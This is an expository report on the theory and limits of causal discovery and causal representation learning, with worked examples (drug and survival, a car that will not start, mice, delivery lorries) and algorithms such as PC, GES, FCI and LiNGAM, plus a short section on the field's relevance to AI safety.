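# The limits of causal discovery, and causal representation learning as a route to AI safety

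## Causal models, causal discovery and causal representation learning

Causal discovery means working out from data which measured quantities cause which others. A typical input is a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement, and the output is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Causal representation learning is harder because the columns aren't given. The input is raw data, such as pixels, text or the activations of a neural network, and the method has to find both the quantities that act as causes and effects and the arrows between them. Both fields rest on a mathematical theory of causation that owes much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They bear on AI safety because some researchers hope that systems built on causes would behave more predictably in unfamiliar conditions than today's systems, which mostly exploit correlations. Whether that hope is reasonable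 depends on how much about causes can be recovered from data, which in theory is fairly limited without assumptions.

### A drug, a symptom and a survival rate

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) work through a small medical model in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that contains most of the difficulties discussed later.

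The model has three measured variables, each equal to 0 or 1: hypertension (Z), a drug (X) and survival (Y). Behind them is a natural resistance to the disease (R), which a quarter of the population has and which nobody measures. The equations amount to this:

- Resistant patients have hypertension with probability 0.95. Other patients never have it.
- Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of patients without it.
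- With the drug, resistant patients survive and all others die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

The percentages come from the noise terms. For example, X's noise term is 1 with probability 0.9, in which case X equals Z. Otherwise, X equals 1 − Z.

The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: R → Z, R → Y, Z → X and X → Y. It contains no cycles. R is a latent variable, meaning that it influences the measured variables but is not itself measured. Because R affects both Z and Y, the three measured variables are not causally sufficient, which would require that no common cause be left out. Each equation describes a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. The probability of any full set of values is the product of the mechanisms: P(R) · P(Z given R) · P(X given Z) · P(Y given X and R).

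Now suppose a health official has only the hospital records. In these records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, which makes the drug look excellent.

An intervention is an outside change to one or more mechanisms. Giving everyone the drug, written do(X = 1), means replacing the equation for X with the constant 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. Under this policy only resistant patients survive, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.25. If nobody gets the drug, the survival rate is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.40. The drug therefore lowers average survival by 15 percentage points, although in the records survival is more than 40 points higher among patients who took it. This gap arises because doctors prescribe the drug for hypertension, which only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of the patients who took the drug were resistant,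 against about 5% of those who did not.

Fixing a variable at a constant is a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes a variable's mechanism without cutting the variable off from its causes, as when a new guideline makes doctors prescribe somewhat less often. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) distinguishes hard interventions from soft ones and from those where the learner does not know which mechanism changed. These distinctions matter later because many theorems hold only for hard interventions on known targets.

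A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this same case had something been different. To find out whether patients who died without the drug would have lived with it, one keeps each patient's resistance and noise terms as they were and changes only X. These patients make up 48.3% of the population, and the resistant ones among them, whom the drug would have saved, make up 1.05% of the population. The drug would therefore have saved about 2% of the patients who died without it. The same calculation shows that nearly 90% of those who survived without the drug would have died on it. The doctors were therefore choosing rather well, even though giving everyone the drug would be disastrous. No experiment could show this directly, since one cannot give the drug to a patient who has already died without it. The graph and its probabilities would not be enough either. As Schölkopf and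 colleagues point out, many combinations of function and noise yield the same conditional probabilities, and counterfactuals depend on which combination is the true one.

### Why data at one level leave the next level open

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association covers what we can learn by observing, such as what a symptom implies about a disease. Intervention covers the results of acting, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions concern a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. In the drug example, the survival rates of 74%, 25% and 2% are answers to one question at each level, and all three come from the same equations.

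In practice nobody has the equations, only data. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level does not determine all the answers at the next. They call this the causal hierarchy theorem. "Complete" means the true probabilities, as if from an infinite sample, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help. A level collapses to a lower one, for a given model, if every other model with the same lower-level probabilities also has the same higher-level ones. The models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models with a fixed, finite set of variables has probability 0 of being one of them.

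Two causal models can produce the same data but predict different effects of an intervention. Suppose hospital records show a quarter of patients in each of the four combinations of drug or no drug, survival or death. In one model, two separate fair coins decide who takes the drug and who survives, and the drug does nothing. In the other, a patient takes the drug when the two coins match. She survives if the first coin lands heads, and also if she takes the drug when the first coin is tails and the second is heads. The records don't show this effect of the drug, because a patient whose coins differ doesn't take it. Both models therefore produce the same records, but if doctors gave everyone the drug, 75% would survive under the second model and 50% under the first.

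A randomized trial would distinguish these two models, but it would not answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a trial finds 50% survival with the drug and 50% without. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or half of all patients may survive only with it and the other half only without it. In the first case, a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway, while in the second, the drug killed her. Repeating the trial cannot distinguish the two cases.

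Experiments do sometimes determine every counterfactual, for example when Y simply copies X. Bareinboim and colleagues show that such exceptions form a negligible set, and that observational data alone never determine the effects of every intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a parallel result using a different definition of negligible. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which roughly means a set that is negligible in the topological sense.

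The theorem guarantees only that at least one higher-level question will remain unanswered for an investigator who assumes nothing about the model. It does not make every causal question unanswerable. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking it as a general impossibility result, and much of their own work concerns the assumptions that justify drawing higher-level conclusions from lower-level data.

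### Identifiability, and answers that come as a set

A quantity is identifiable, under stated assumptions and from a stated kind of data, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data distribution also agree on the quantity. If a quantity is not identifiable, no algorithm can determine it from that kind of data under those assumptions, however large the sample.

The drug example shows how an assumption can do the work of an experiment. Suppose the official has the hospital records and also knows the causal graph. She can then split the patients by hypertension and average over the two groups:

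P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1 given X = 1, Z = 1) · P(Z = 1) + P(Y = 1 given X = 1, Z = 0) · P(Z = 0)

Patients with hypertension are 23.75% of the population, and all of them who took the drug survived. Among the remaining 76.25%, only about 1.6% of those who took it survived. The average survival rate, weighted by group size, is 0.25. This matches the result of the intervention, and the official got it without treating anyone or measuring resistance. The calculation is valid because, according to the graph, doctors look at hypertension and nothing else that affects survival. If they had also guessed at resistance from an unrecorded sign, the same formula would give a wrong number, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, worked out in full which causal questions can be answered this way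 from lower-level information when the graph is known.

In this calculation the official already had the graph. Causal discovery tries to infer the graph from data, and usually yields an ambiguity class, the set of all answers that fit the data and the assumptions equally well. Schölkopf and colleagues use the old example of storks and human births, whose frequencies correlate across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, all three graphs can produce the same joint distribution of storks and births, so observational data on those two variables cannot rule any of them out. With three or more variables, the data can narrow the choice, because different graphs can imply different conditional independences. Even then, independences alone can narrow it only to a Markov equivalence class, the set of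 graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

Some ambiguity is harmless. A method that recovers temperature without fixing the unit has still recovered temperature, but one that recovers only an unknown blend of temperature and pressure is of little use to someone who wants to act on temperature alone. The usefulness of an identifiability result therefore depends on the ambiguity it allows, so that is the part of the theorem to read first.

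### When nobody supplies the variables

In every example so far, the variables were given. Somebody had decided that hypertension was worth recording, and that decision drew on a good deal of medical knowledge. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that most work on causality starts from given variables, and they define causal representation learning as "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations". In their formulation, the causal variables S₁, …, Sₙ follow a structural causal model, but the learner never observes these latent variables. It observes O = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where O is something like an image and the mixing function G is unknown and generally nonlinear.

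Uhler and Zhang (2025), in *Causal Structure and Representation Learning with Biomedical Applications*, compare causal discovery with causal representation learning. Ice cream sales and sunburn rise together because sunny weather causes both. An investigator who has measured all three faces a causal discovery problem. Sales and sunburn are independent once the weather is held fixed, so no arrow joins them. An experiment can add directions. A promotion that raises ice cream sales doesn't change the weather, so sales are not a cause of the weather. In a microscope image of a cell, no single pixel is a plausible cause of anything, though the shape of the cell or the amount of a certain protein in it might be. The investigator then faces a causal representation learning problem and has to recover the variables, the causal relations among them and the mixing function together.

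In causal representation learning, the investigator may not have measured any of the causal variables directly. This differs from causal discovery with latent variables, where she has measured some of them directly and worries about the ones she missed.

Sometimes the raw data are too coarse for any method to recover the causal variables. Uhler and Zhang take an example from earlier work: total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds of lipoprotein. Lowering the low-density kind reduces the risk of heart disease, but lowering the high-density kind does not. The effect of lowering total cholesterol therefore depends on how it is done, so it is not a single intervention, and no method can separate the two quantities if only their sum is measured. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that it is also hard to state general conditions under which coarse variables support a causal model with well-defined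 interventions. They expect that full recovery will often be an unreasonable goal, and that the variables a method can extract will depend on which interventions and changes appear in its data.

The main reason Schölkopf and colleagues give for learning causal models is that mechanisms tend to change one at a time. They describe the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different proportions of high and low stations, so the overall data differ, but the mechanism that makes high places colder is much the same in both. A model fitted to Austrian data that predicts temperature from altitude should therefore also work in Switzerland, while one that predicts altitude from temperature has the Austrian proportions built into it and will need refitting. This report calls Austria and Switzerland two environments, meaning settings in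 which some mechanisms differ and the rest stay the same. A model trained in one environment and used in another faces a distribution shift. Schölkopf and colleagues conjecture that small shifts usually involve changes to only a few mechanisms, and a good deal of the case for causal representations depends on this hypothesis.

### How the subject reached AI safety

The AI safety discussion took up the limits of causal discovery and causal representation learning at about the same time. Jaime Sevilla published an essay on the limits of graphical causal discovery in 2021. In November of that year, PabloAMC (2021) proposed representing human preferences in a causal model in *A FLI postdoctoral grant application*. Proposals to learn such models with causal representation learning followed from 2022 on. A researcher's profile at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on risks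 from advanced AI, mentions the same interest and includes the question of whether causal representations of preferences could make systems "more robust and interpretable".

Part of the motive was a general argument about capable AI. A system that acts in the world needs some model of the effects of its actions, and it may well learn that model from data without anyone designing it. If the model is slightly wrong, the errors may appear only when conditions differ from those in training. People who care about safety would then want to know what causal model a system has learned and whether it is correct. The argument is plausible, but it does not imply that a system needs causal knowledge of everything. For example, the correlation between fire alarms and fires is reason enough to leave a building when an alarm sounds.

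Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply causal concepts to reward modelling, in which developers fit a model to people's preferences among a chatbot's answers and use it to steer the chatbot's training. The persistent problems they list include confounding by user-specific factors and mistaking something that merely correlates with a preference for a cause of it.

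Researchers hope these proposals will bring three benefits. A predictor that relies on causal variables should stay accurate under a distribution shift, provided the mechanisms it depends on have not changed. A system that learns what causes people to prefer one outcome to another should be less likely to pursue something that merely accompanied their choices in the training data, such as the length or confident tone of an answer. And if researchers could find the causal variables inside a trained network, their explanations of its behaviour should still hold in conditions where it has not been tested.

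## What conditional independences reveal about a causal graph

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if learning A does not help us predict B once we know C. In symbols, P(A, B given C) = P(A given C) · P(B given C). This is a property of the joint distribution, so researchers can test it on existing records without running an experiment. The oldest family of causal discovery algorithms uses only conditional independences.

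### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose an old car has a flat battery (X) on 10% of mornings and, independently, an empty tank (Y) on 10% of mornings. Either problem stops the car from starting (Z), and the car also fails to start on 10% of the mornings when it has neither problem. When the car fails to start, its owner is more likely to be late for work (W). The causal graph is X → Z ← Y, with a further arrow Z → W.

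The flat battery, the car's failure to start and the owner's lateness form a chain, X → Z → W. Flat batteries are correlated with lateness, but once we know whether the car started, the state of the battery doesn't help us predict whether the owner was late. Suppose the owner also phones a garage when the car fails to start. Lateness and phone calls then form a fork, with the failure as their common cause. They are also correlated, and become independent once we know whether the car started, so a chain and a fork produce the same pattern in the data.

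A collider is a variable that two arrows point to, such as Z in X → Z ← Y, and it produces the opposite pattern. Over all mornings, flat batteries and empty tanks are independent. But among the mornings when the car failed, the battery was flat about 53% of the time if there was fuel in the tank and only 10% of the time if the tank was empty, because an empty tank already accounts for the failure. Conditioning on the collider has created a dependence between two otherwise independent causes. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as the owner's lateness, creates a weaker dependence.

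Longer paths combine these patterns, and a rule called d-separation covers all of them. Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, define it for paths that follow the edges of the graph in either direction. A set of variables C blocks a path if at least one of two things is true:

- The path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in C.
- The path has a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in C.

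C d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

Squires and Uhler illustrate the rule with mice. A male and an unrelated female either both have a genetic modification that increases weight or both lack it. Their weights influence their offspring's weight, which influences the grandchild's weight. Two paths connect the parents' weights. The path through the modification is a fork, so conditioning on the modification blocks it. The path through the offspring's weight has a collider there, so it stays blocked as long as C includes neither the offspring's weight nor the grandchild's. The modification alone therefore d-separates the parents' weights. If an analyst also controls for the grandchild's weight, the parents' weights become dependent again, so controlling for more variables is not always safer.

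### Three assumptions

The rule describes a graph, while independences belong to data. Causal discovery needs assumptions to connect the two, and the standard methods make three.

The Markov condition is that every variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Equivalently, under mild technical conditions, every d-separation in the graph implies a conditional independence in the distribution. The condition holds for any structural causal model whose graph has no cycles and whose noise terms are independent.

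Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, is the assumption that every conditional independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. It fails when effects along different paths cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation is also a problem in finite samples, because the remaining dependence can be too weak to detect.

The third assumption, causal sufficiency, is that no common cause is left out. It failed in the drug example because nobody measured resistance. Zanga, Ozkirimli and Stella (2023) remark in *A Survey on Causal Discovery* that this assumption rarely holds in the real world. Without it, the Markov condition can fail for the graph over the measured variables, even if it holds for a larger graph that includes the missing causes.

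If all three assumptions hold, the independences in the distribution exactly match the d-separations in the true graph. Any remaining uncertainty comes from other graphs with the same d-separations.

### Which graphs have the same independences

In a 1990 paper, now online as *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013), Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl worked out which causal graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction, and a collider A → B ← C is unshielded if A and C are not adjacent. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders.

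We can infer from the data which variables are adjacent. Adjacent variables remain dependent whatever else we condition on, because no set of other variables can block a direct arrow. Two variables that are not adjacent are always independent given some set of other variables. Since the graph has no cycles, at least one of the two is not a cause of the other, and by the Markov condition, conditioning on that variable's direct causes makes the two independent.

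*An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies Has a Causal Explanation* (Verma and Pearl, 2013) shows that conditional independences also reveal unshielded colliders. Suppose A and C are not adjacent but both are adjacent to B. Every set that separates A from C includes B if B is the middle of a chain or a fork, and excludes B if B is a collider. Checking whether a single separating set contains B is therefore enough to tell whether B is a collider. When A and C are adjacent, no separating set exists, so this method can't be used.

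An essential graph is the usual way to draw an equivalence class. It includes all the adjacencies, but an edge has an arrowhead only if it points the same way in every graph in the class. The other edges are undirected.

Squires and Uhler report a computer enumeration of all classes on up to ten variables. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes. On ten variables there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and a class contains slightly under four of them on average. About 28% of the classes contain a single graph, so the independences determine every arrow. The share of graphs that are uniquely determined is smaller, because a graph picked at random is more likely to come from a large class. Mayo-Wilson's *The Limits of Piecemeal Causal Inference* cites a proof by Bertran Steinsky that this share approaches about one in fourteen as the number of variables grows.

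Class sizes also vary widely around the average of four. If every pair among ten variables is adjacent, there are no conditional independences, and each of the 3,628,800 orderings of the variables gives a different graph in the same class.

### The PC algorithm, step by step

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses this theorem to find first the adjacencies and then the arrowheads. Suppose we run it on daily records of the old car, with enough mornings for every independence test to be correct.

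PC begins by joining every pair of variables with an undirected edge. With four variables, this gives six edges: X–Y, X–Z, X–W, Y–Z, Y–W and Z–W. It then tests each pair for independence without conditioning on anything. Only the battery and the tank turn out to be independent, so PC deletes X–Y and records that the empty set separated them.

Next, PC conditions on one variable at a time. Given Z, the battery is independent of lateness, so PC deletes X–W. It deletes Y–W for the same reason and records {Z} as the separating set for both pairs. No test with one or two conditioning variables removes the three remaining edges, X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W. PC saves time by conditioning only on variables that are still adjacent to one of the pair. Huber's *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* credits PC with this improvement over an earlier algorithm by Verma and Pearl.

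PC next looks for unshielded colliders. X and Y are not adjacent, both are adjacent to Z, and the set that separated them did not include Z, so Z must be a collider, X → Z ← Y. The sets that separated W from X and from Y did include Z, so Z is not a collider between W and either of them.

Only the direction of Z–W is still unknown. If the arrow ran from W to Z, it would meet X → Z at Z and form a new unshielded collider, because X and W are not adjacent. PC has already ruled that out, so the arrow must run from Z to W, and the direction of every edge in the graph is now known.

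This last inference is one of four orientation rules named after Christopher Meek. Each rule directs an edge when the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new unshielded collider. Uhler and Zhang explain that the rules are complete, so PC directs every edge whose direction the independences determine.

Huber runs PC on data from an experiment in which researchers gave some Bulgarian students a leaflet about the effects of coffee production. The three variables are whether a student received the leaflet, the mother's education, and the student's awareness of the waste from coffee production. PC finds a collider at awareness, with arrows from the leaflet and the mother's education. This is an easy test, since random assignment had already made the first two variables independent, but it shows that PC can infer arrows from real data.

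Suppose that nobody recorded the fuel level. PC then has data on only X, Z and W, which form the chain X → Z → W. It deletes X–W because Z separates the pair, marks Z as a non-collider, and returns X–Z–W with no arrowheads. Three graphs fit equally well: X → Z → W, X ← Z ← W and X ← Z → W. Charging the battery would affect W only under the first. In the four-variable case, PC could direct the arrow from Z to W only because the records included a second cause of Z, the fuel level, which someone interested only in batteries and lateness might easily have left out.

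Common sense is enough to choose between the three graphs in this example, because being late for work does not drain a battery. Huber mentions the order of events in time as another source of such knowledge. Researchers may have no comparable knowledge about genes or economic indicators.

The example also assumes that every test gives the right result. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, a tutorial on these algorithms, warns that a single incorrect test can affect the entire structure.

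### Searching by score

A second family of methods gives each graph a score for how well it fits the data and looks for the best one. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, which Zanga and colleagues write as

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

where k is the number of parameters in the model, n is the sample size and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach on the data. Lower is better. An extra edge can only improve the fit, but it also adds parameters, so it lowers the BIC only if the improvement outweighs the penalty.

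The penalty matters because a graph with too many edges can reproduce any distribution that the true graph can. Uhler and Zhang describe a theorem that if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold for the true graph, any other graph that satisfies the Markov condition for the same distribution is either equivalent to the true one or has more edges. For example, if the true graph is X → Z ← Y, which has two edges, any non-equivalent graph that satisfies the Markov condition has all three possible edges.

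Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, looks for the best score by moving between equivalence classes. It starts with no edges and repeatedly adds whichever edge improves the score most, until no addition helps. It then removes edges in the same way. The second phase is necessary because an edge added early can become redundant. For example, an edge between the battery and lateness would improve the score of an empty graph, but it is unnecessary once the edges through Z are in place.

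Under the three assumptions and with a suitable score, GES is guaranteed to find the true equivalence class as the sample grows without limit. It cannot identify the true graph within that class, because the usual discrete and linear Gaussian models fit all graphs in a class equally well. Scores therefore have the same limit as independence tests.

### What the search costs

Finding the highest-scoring graph for an arbitrary dataset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is consistent with the guarantee for GES, which concerns unlimited data that satisfy the assumptions. On a finite dataset, GES may stop at a graph with a lower score. Squires and Uhler describe exact methods that do find the highest-scoring graph, using techniques such as integer programming, but these take longer to run.

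In the worst case, a method may have to test every possible conditioning set to establish that two variables are adjacent. With p variables, each pair has 2ᵖ⁻² such sets, or about 268 million when p is 30. PC usually avoids most of these tests, but Uhler and Zhang note that the number it may need still grows roughly as p raised to the power d, where d is the largest number of direct causes of any one variable.

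They also show that part of this testing is unavoidable. Let s be the size of the largest group of variables in the essential graph in which undirected edges join every pair. For any set of fewer than 2ˢ − s − 1 tests, some other equivalence class would give the same results. If the group has 20 variables, any method based on independence tests therefore needs more than a million tests.

The same paper's algorithm, greedy ancestral search, comes close to this bound, with a number of tests that grows at most as p to a power proportional to s. It can need far fewer tests than PC. For example, a variable with 20 independent causes has d = 20, but all the arrows into it are identifiable, so s is only 1. The algorithm saves tests by working out early which variables come before which others. Most of the difficulty is in finding this ordering, because given a correct causal ordering of all the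 variables, one test per pair would settle whether an edge exists, or 4,950 tests for 100 variables.

### When common causes are hidden

Everything so far has assumed causal sufficiency. That assumption fails if the experimenter with the mice forgets to record the genetic modification. The parents' weights are correlated, but no measured variable explains why, so PC keeps an edge between them, as if one mouse's weight affected the other's. According to Zanga and colleagues, GES is likely to make the same mistake and join the two ends of a fork whose middle variable is hidden.

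The false edge also prevents PC from directing any edges, because it shields the collider at the offspring's weight. When the modification is in the data, the parents' weights are not adjacent, so this collider is unshielded and PC correctly directs three of the five edges.

Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, is an extension of PC that allows for hidden common causes. It too starts by deleting edges between variables that some set separates, though an edge that survives now means only that no set of measured variables separates the pair. The two variables may have a hidden common cause and no direct link. FCI then works on each end of an edge separately. Every end starts as a circle, meaning "unknown", and FCI replaces it with an arrowhead or a tail when the independences allow. An arrowhead at B on the edge between A and B means that B does not cause A. The possible results, following Zanga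 and colleagues, are these:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, perhaps indirectly. A hidden common cause may also be present. |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden common cause. |
| A ∘→ B | B does not cause A. Either A causes B, or they share a hidden common cause, or both. |
| A ∘–∘ B | Any of these remains possible, in either direction. |

On the old car, FCI returns X ∘→ Z ←∘ Y and Z → W. The circles at X and Y mean that FCI cannot determine whether X and Y cause Z. For example, the independences would be the same if flat batteries did not stop the car and cold weather caused both the flat batteries and the car's failure to start.

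The arrow from Z to W remains certain, even though much else has become uncertain. Suppose a hidden variable, such as the owner's carelessness, caused both the failures and the lateness. Z would then be a collider on the path from the battery through Z and carelessness to lateness, and conditioning on Z would open that path. Battery and lateness would be dependent given Z, but in the data they are independent. So in this case the records alone establish that Z causes W and that no hidden common cause contributes to their correlation.

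FCI can also detect a hidden cause. In the ice cream and sunburn example, suppose the data omit the weather but include ice cream promotions, which affect only sales, and free sunscreen, which affects only sunburn. Promotions are independent of sunburn, so sales must be a collider between them, and FCI puts an arrowhead at sales on the edge between sales and sunburn. Sunscreen is independent of sales, so FCI puts an arrowhead at the sunburn end too. The resulting edge, sales ↔ sunburn, means that the two share an unrecorded common cause, although FCI cannot identify that cause as the weather.

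These successes depend on having the right extra variables. For the three-variable chain, FCI returns X ∘–∘ Z ∘–∘ W, which is compatible with many more explanations than the three graphs PC leaves. For the mice without the modification, FCI puts circles at both ends of every edge. This output is correct, whereas PC's included a false edge, but it is of little use to a breeder.

Squires and Uhler point out that hidden variables can also constrain a distribution in ways other than conditional independences, including through equations known as Verma constraints and various inequalities. FCI ignores these constraints, so its output is the most one can learn from conditional independences alone, but one may be able to learn more from the full distribution.

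### Selection bias

Even a sample that records every relevant variable can mislead if it has selection bias, which arises when the chance that a case enters the data depends on the values of its variables. Suppose the records of the old car cover only the mornings when it failed to start and was taken to a garage. In those records the battery is flat in 10% of the cases with an empty tank and in 53% of the cases with fuel. Selecting these mornings conditions on a collider, the car's failure to start. PC would therefore put an edge between battery and tank, and a larger sample from the same garage would make this error look more certain.

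FCI is meant to allow for selection bias as well as hidden common causes, and the general form of its graphs includes an additional kind of undirected edge for this purpose. But the theory is less complete for selection bias than for hidden variables. Squires and Uhler know of no graphical representation that captures every constraint that selection can impose on a distribution.

### Combining studies that measure different variables

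In medicine and the social sciences, one study rarely measures everything of interest, because tests cost money and some combinations of facts would identify the participants. Researchers therefore combine many smaller studies with overlapping variables. Mayo-Wilson shows that this loses causal information even when every study is infinitely large, the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, and there are no hidden common causes.

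In his example, one theory holds that intelligence affects college admission only by raising grades and test scores. A rival theory adds a direct arrow from intelligence to admission. The only way to rule out this arrow is to find that intelligence and admission are independent given both grades and test scores, which requires data on all four variables for the same people. If a study omits test scores, intelligence and admission are still dependent given grades, even without the direct arrow, because intelligence also affects admission through test scores. The same problem arises if the study omits grades. Both theories imply the same independences among any three of the variables, so four studies that each omit a different variable cannot distinguish them, however many students take part.

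For any number of variables n ≥ 2, some pair of graphs with different adjacencies would produce the same results in every study that omits at least one variable. How much such graphs can differ depends on how many variables each study measures. If researchers can measure every combination that omits just one variable, two graphs that fit all the results each have at most one adjacency that the other lacks, although one may have up to n − 3 unshielded colliders that the other lacks.

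Studies that measure fewer variables are much worse at distinguishing causal graphs. If each study measures at most k of the n variables, one graph may contain (n − k + 1)(n − k)/2 direct links that are missing from another graph the studies can't distinguish from it. With ten variables measured five at a time, that is 15 of the 45 possible links.

Combining studies loses no information when the true graph is sparse enough. Mayo-Wilson proves this for graphs with fewer than 2k − 2 links, provided that the studies cover every set of k variables. For studies of five variables, this means seven links or fewer. However, for any fixed limit on study size, the proportion of all graphs for which some information is lost approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

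That last result treats all graphs as equally likely, and Mayo-Wilson cautions that researchers seldom have reason to think so. He also does not know how quickly the proportion approaches 1, so the loss might be rare for systems of moderate size. Still, he reports that the problem has come up in data on ventilators and blood oxygen in an intensive care unit. Because the variables were measured only in subsets, researchers could not rule out certain direct causal links that a study measuring all of them at once could have ruled out.

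## What noise assumptions, experiments and language models add

When nobody recorded the fuel level, three graphs fitted the old car's records equally well: X → Z → W, X ← Z ← W and X ← Z → W. An investigator who wants a single graph can assume more about the equations, run an experiment, or rely on what people already know about cars, which she might now get from a language model.

### What the noise reveals

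PC cannot direct an edge between two variables on their own, but the shape of their joint distribution sometimes settles the direction.

Suppose a delivery firm's routes take either an hour more or an hour less than average (X = 1 or −1), and traffic independently adds or saves an hour (N = 1 or −1). All four combinations are equally likely. A lorry's lateness is Y = X + N, so it arrives two hours early, on time or two hours late. An analyst who doesn't know whether X or Y is the cause can fit one straight line to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, then look at the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values.

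If she predicts lateness from route length, the best line is Y = X, and the residual is N, the traffic, which is independent of the route. If she predicts route length from lateness, the best line is X = Y/2, and the residual is X − Y/2, which equals (X − N)/2. A lorry that is two hours late must have had both a long route and bad traffic, so its residual is 0, as it is for a lorry that is two hours early. When the lorry is on time, the residual is either 1 or −1. The residual averages 0 whatever the lateness, so it is uncorrelated with lateness, but its size depends on lateness. That could not happen if lateness caused route length through a linear equation with independent noise, so only X → Y fits.

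Now suppose that X and N each have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. The backward residual is still uncorrelated with Y, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero correlation implies independence. The backward model therefore fits perfectly, and no amount of data will reveal the direction. Squires and Uhler cite a proof that, among linear models with additive noise, this symmetry occurs only in the Gaussian case.

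LiNGAM, short for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model", is a family of algorithms that use this asymmetry. One version looks for a variable that none of the others causes, by using it to predict each of them and checking that the residuals are independent of it. It puts this variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest and repeats the search on what remains. If the assumptions hold, the result is the whole graph, not just an equivalence class.

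The assumptions are that all equations are linear, that at most one noise term is Gaussian, and that the noise terms are independent, which excludes hidden common causes. If the noise is Gaussian, both causal directions fit the data. If there is a hidden common cause or the relationship is curved, usually neither direction fits, and an algorithm that has to return an arrow picks the one that fits less badly.

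Additive-noise models do not require linearity. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery with Additive Noise Models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) assumes that Y = f(X) + N, where f can be curved and N is independent of X. Suppose X is how many degrees a room is above or below a comfortable temperature, and discomfort is Y = X² plus a little noise. A discomfort of 4 means the room is about two degrees too warm or too cold, while a discomfort near 0 means it is close to the comfortable temperature. The error in predicting temperature from discomfort therefore grows with discomfort, so no backward model with independent noise fits. This asymmetry reveals the causal direction even if the noise is Gaussian.

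The method fails when f is linear and the noise Gaussian, and in a few other special cases. It also fails if the spread of the noise changes with the cause. This can depend on the choice of scale. For example, if the noise multiplies f instead of being added to it, the assumption is false for the raw values but true for their logarithms. Squires and Uhler mention an extension that allows a further nonlinear distortion after the noise is added. Hidden common causes remain a problem for all these methods.

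An analyst can infer the causal direction even from linear Gaussian data if she assumes that all noise terms have equal variance. In the Gaussian version of the lorry example, the noise variances are 1 and 1 in the true equations and 2 and ½ in the backward ones, so she would correctly reject the backward model. But if the firm records route length in half-hours and lateness in hours, the variances are 4 and 1 in the true equations and 2 and 2 in the backward ones, so she would wrongly choose the backward model.

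A method can perform poorly on finite data even when its assumptions hold. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) simulated data with curved functions and additive Gaussian noise, which suits additive-noise models and violates both of LiNGAM's main assumptions. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of the method's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. On a graph of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease, the additive-noise method scored 0.20 and one version of LiNGAM scored 0.55. Another version scored only 0.17, so the details of the algorithm mattered at least as much as the assumptions.

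### How an experiment splits an equivalence class

Suppose the investigator disconnects the old car's starter on randomly chosen mornings, which is an intervention on Z. If lateness becomes more common on those mornings, the arrow runs from Z to W, and if it doesn't, the arrow runs from W to Z. The investigator can find the direction of the other edge in the same way, by comparing how often the battery is flat on those mornings and on the others. This one experiment is enough to choose among the three graphs.

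Draining the battery would be a less informative experiment. If the car then fails to start, the graph must be X → Z → W. If nothing else changes, X ← Z ← W and X ← Z → W both remain possible.

Squires and Uhler give the general rule for both soft and hard interventions. Given observational data and the results of some experiments, two Markov equivalent graphs remain indistinguishable if and only if, for every experiment, each edge between a target and a non-target points the same way in both graphs. An experiment that targets both ends of an edge therefore provides no direct information about its direction.

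In *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2006), Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed that if each experiment randomizes only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to determine any causal graph over N variables, for N greater than two, and that in the worst case all N − 1 are necessary. They assumed hard interventions, perfect data, faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

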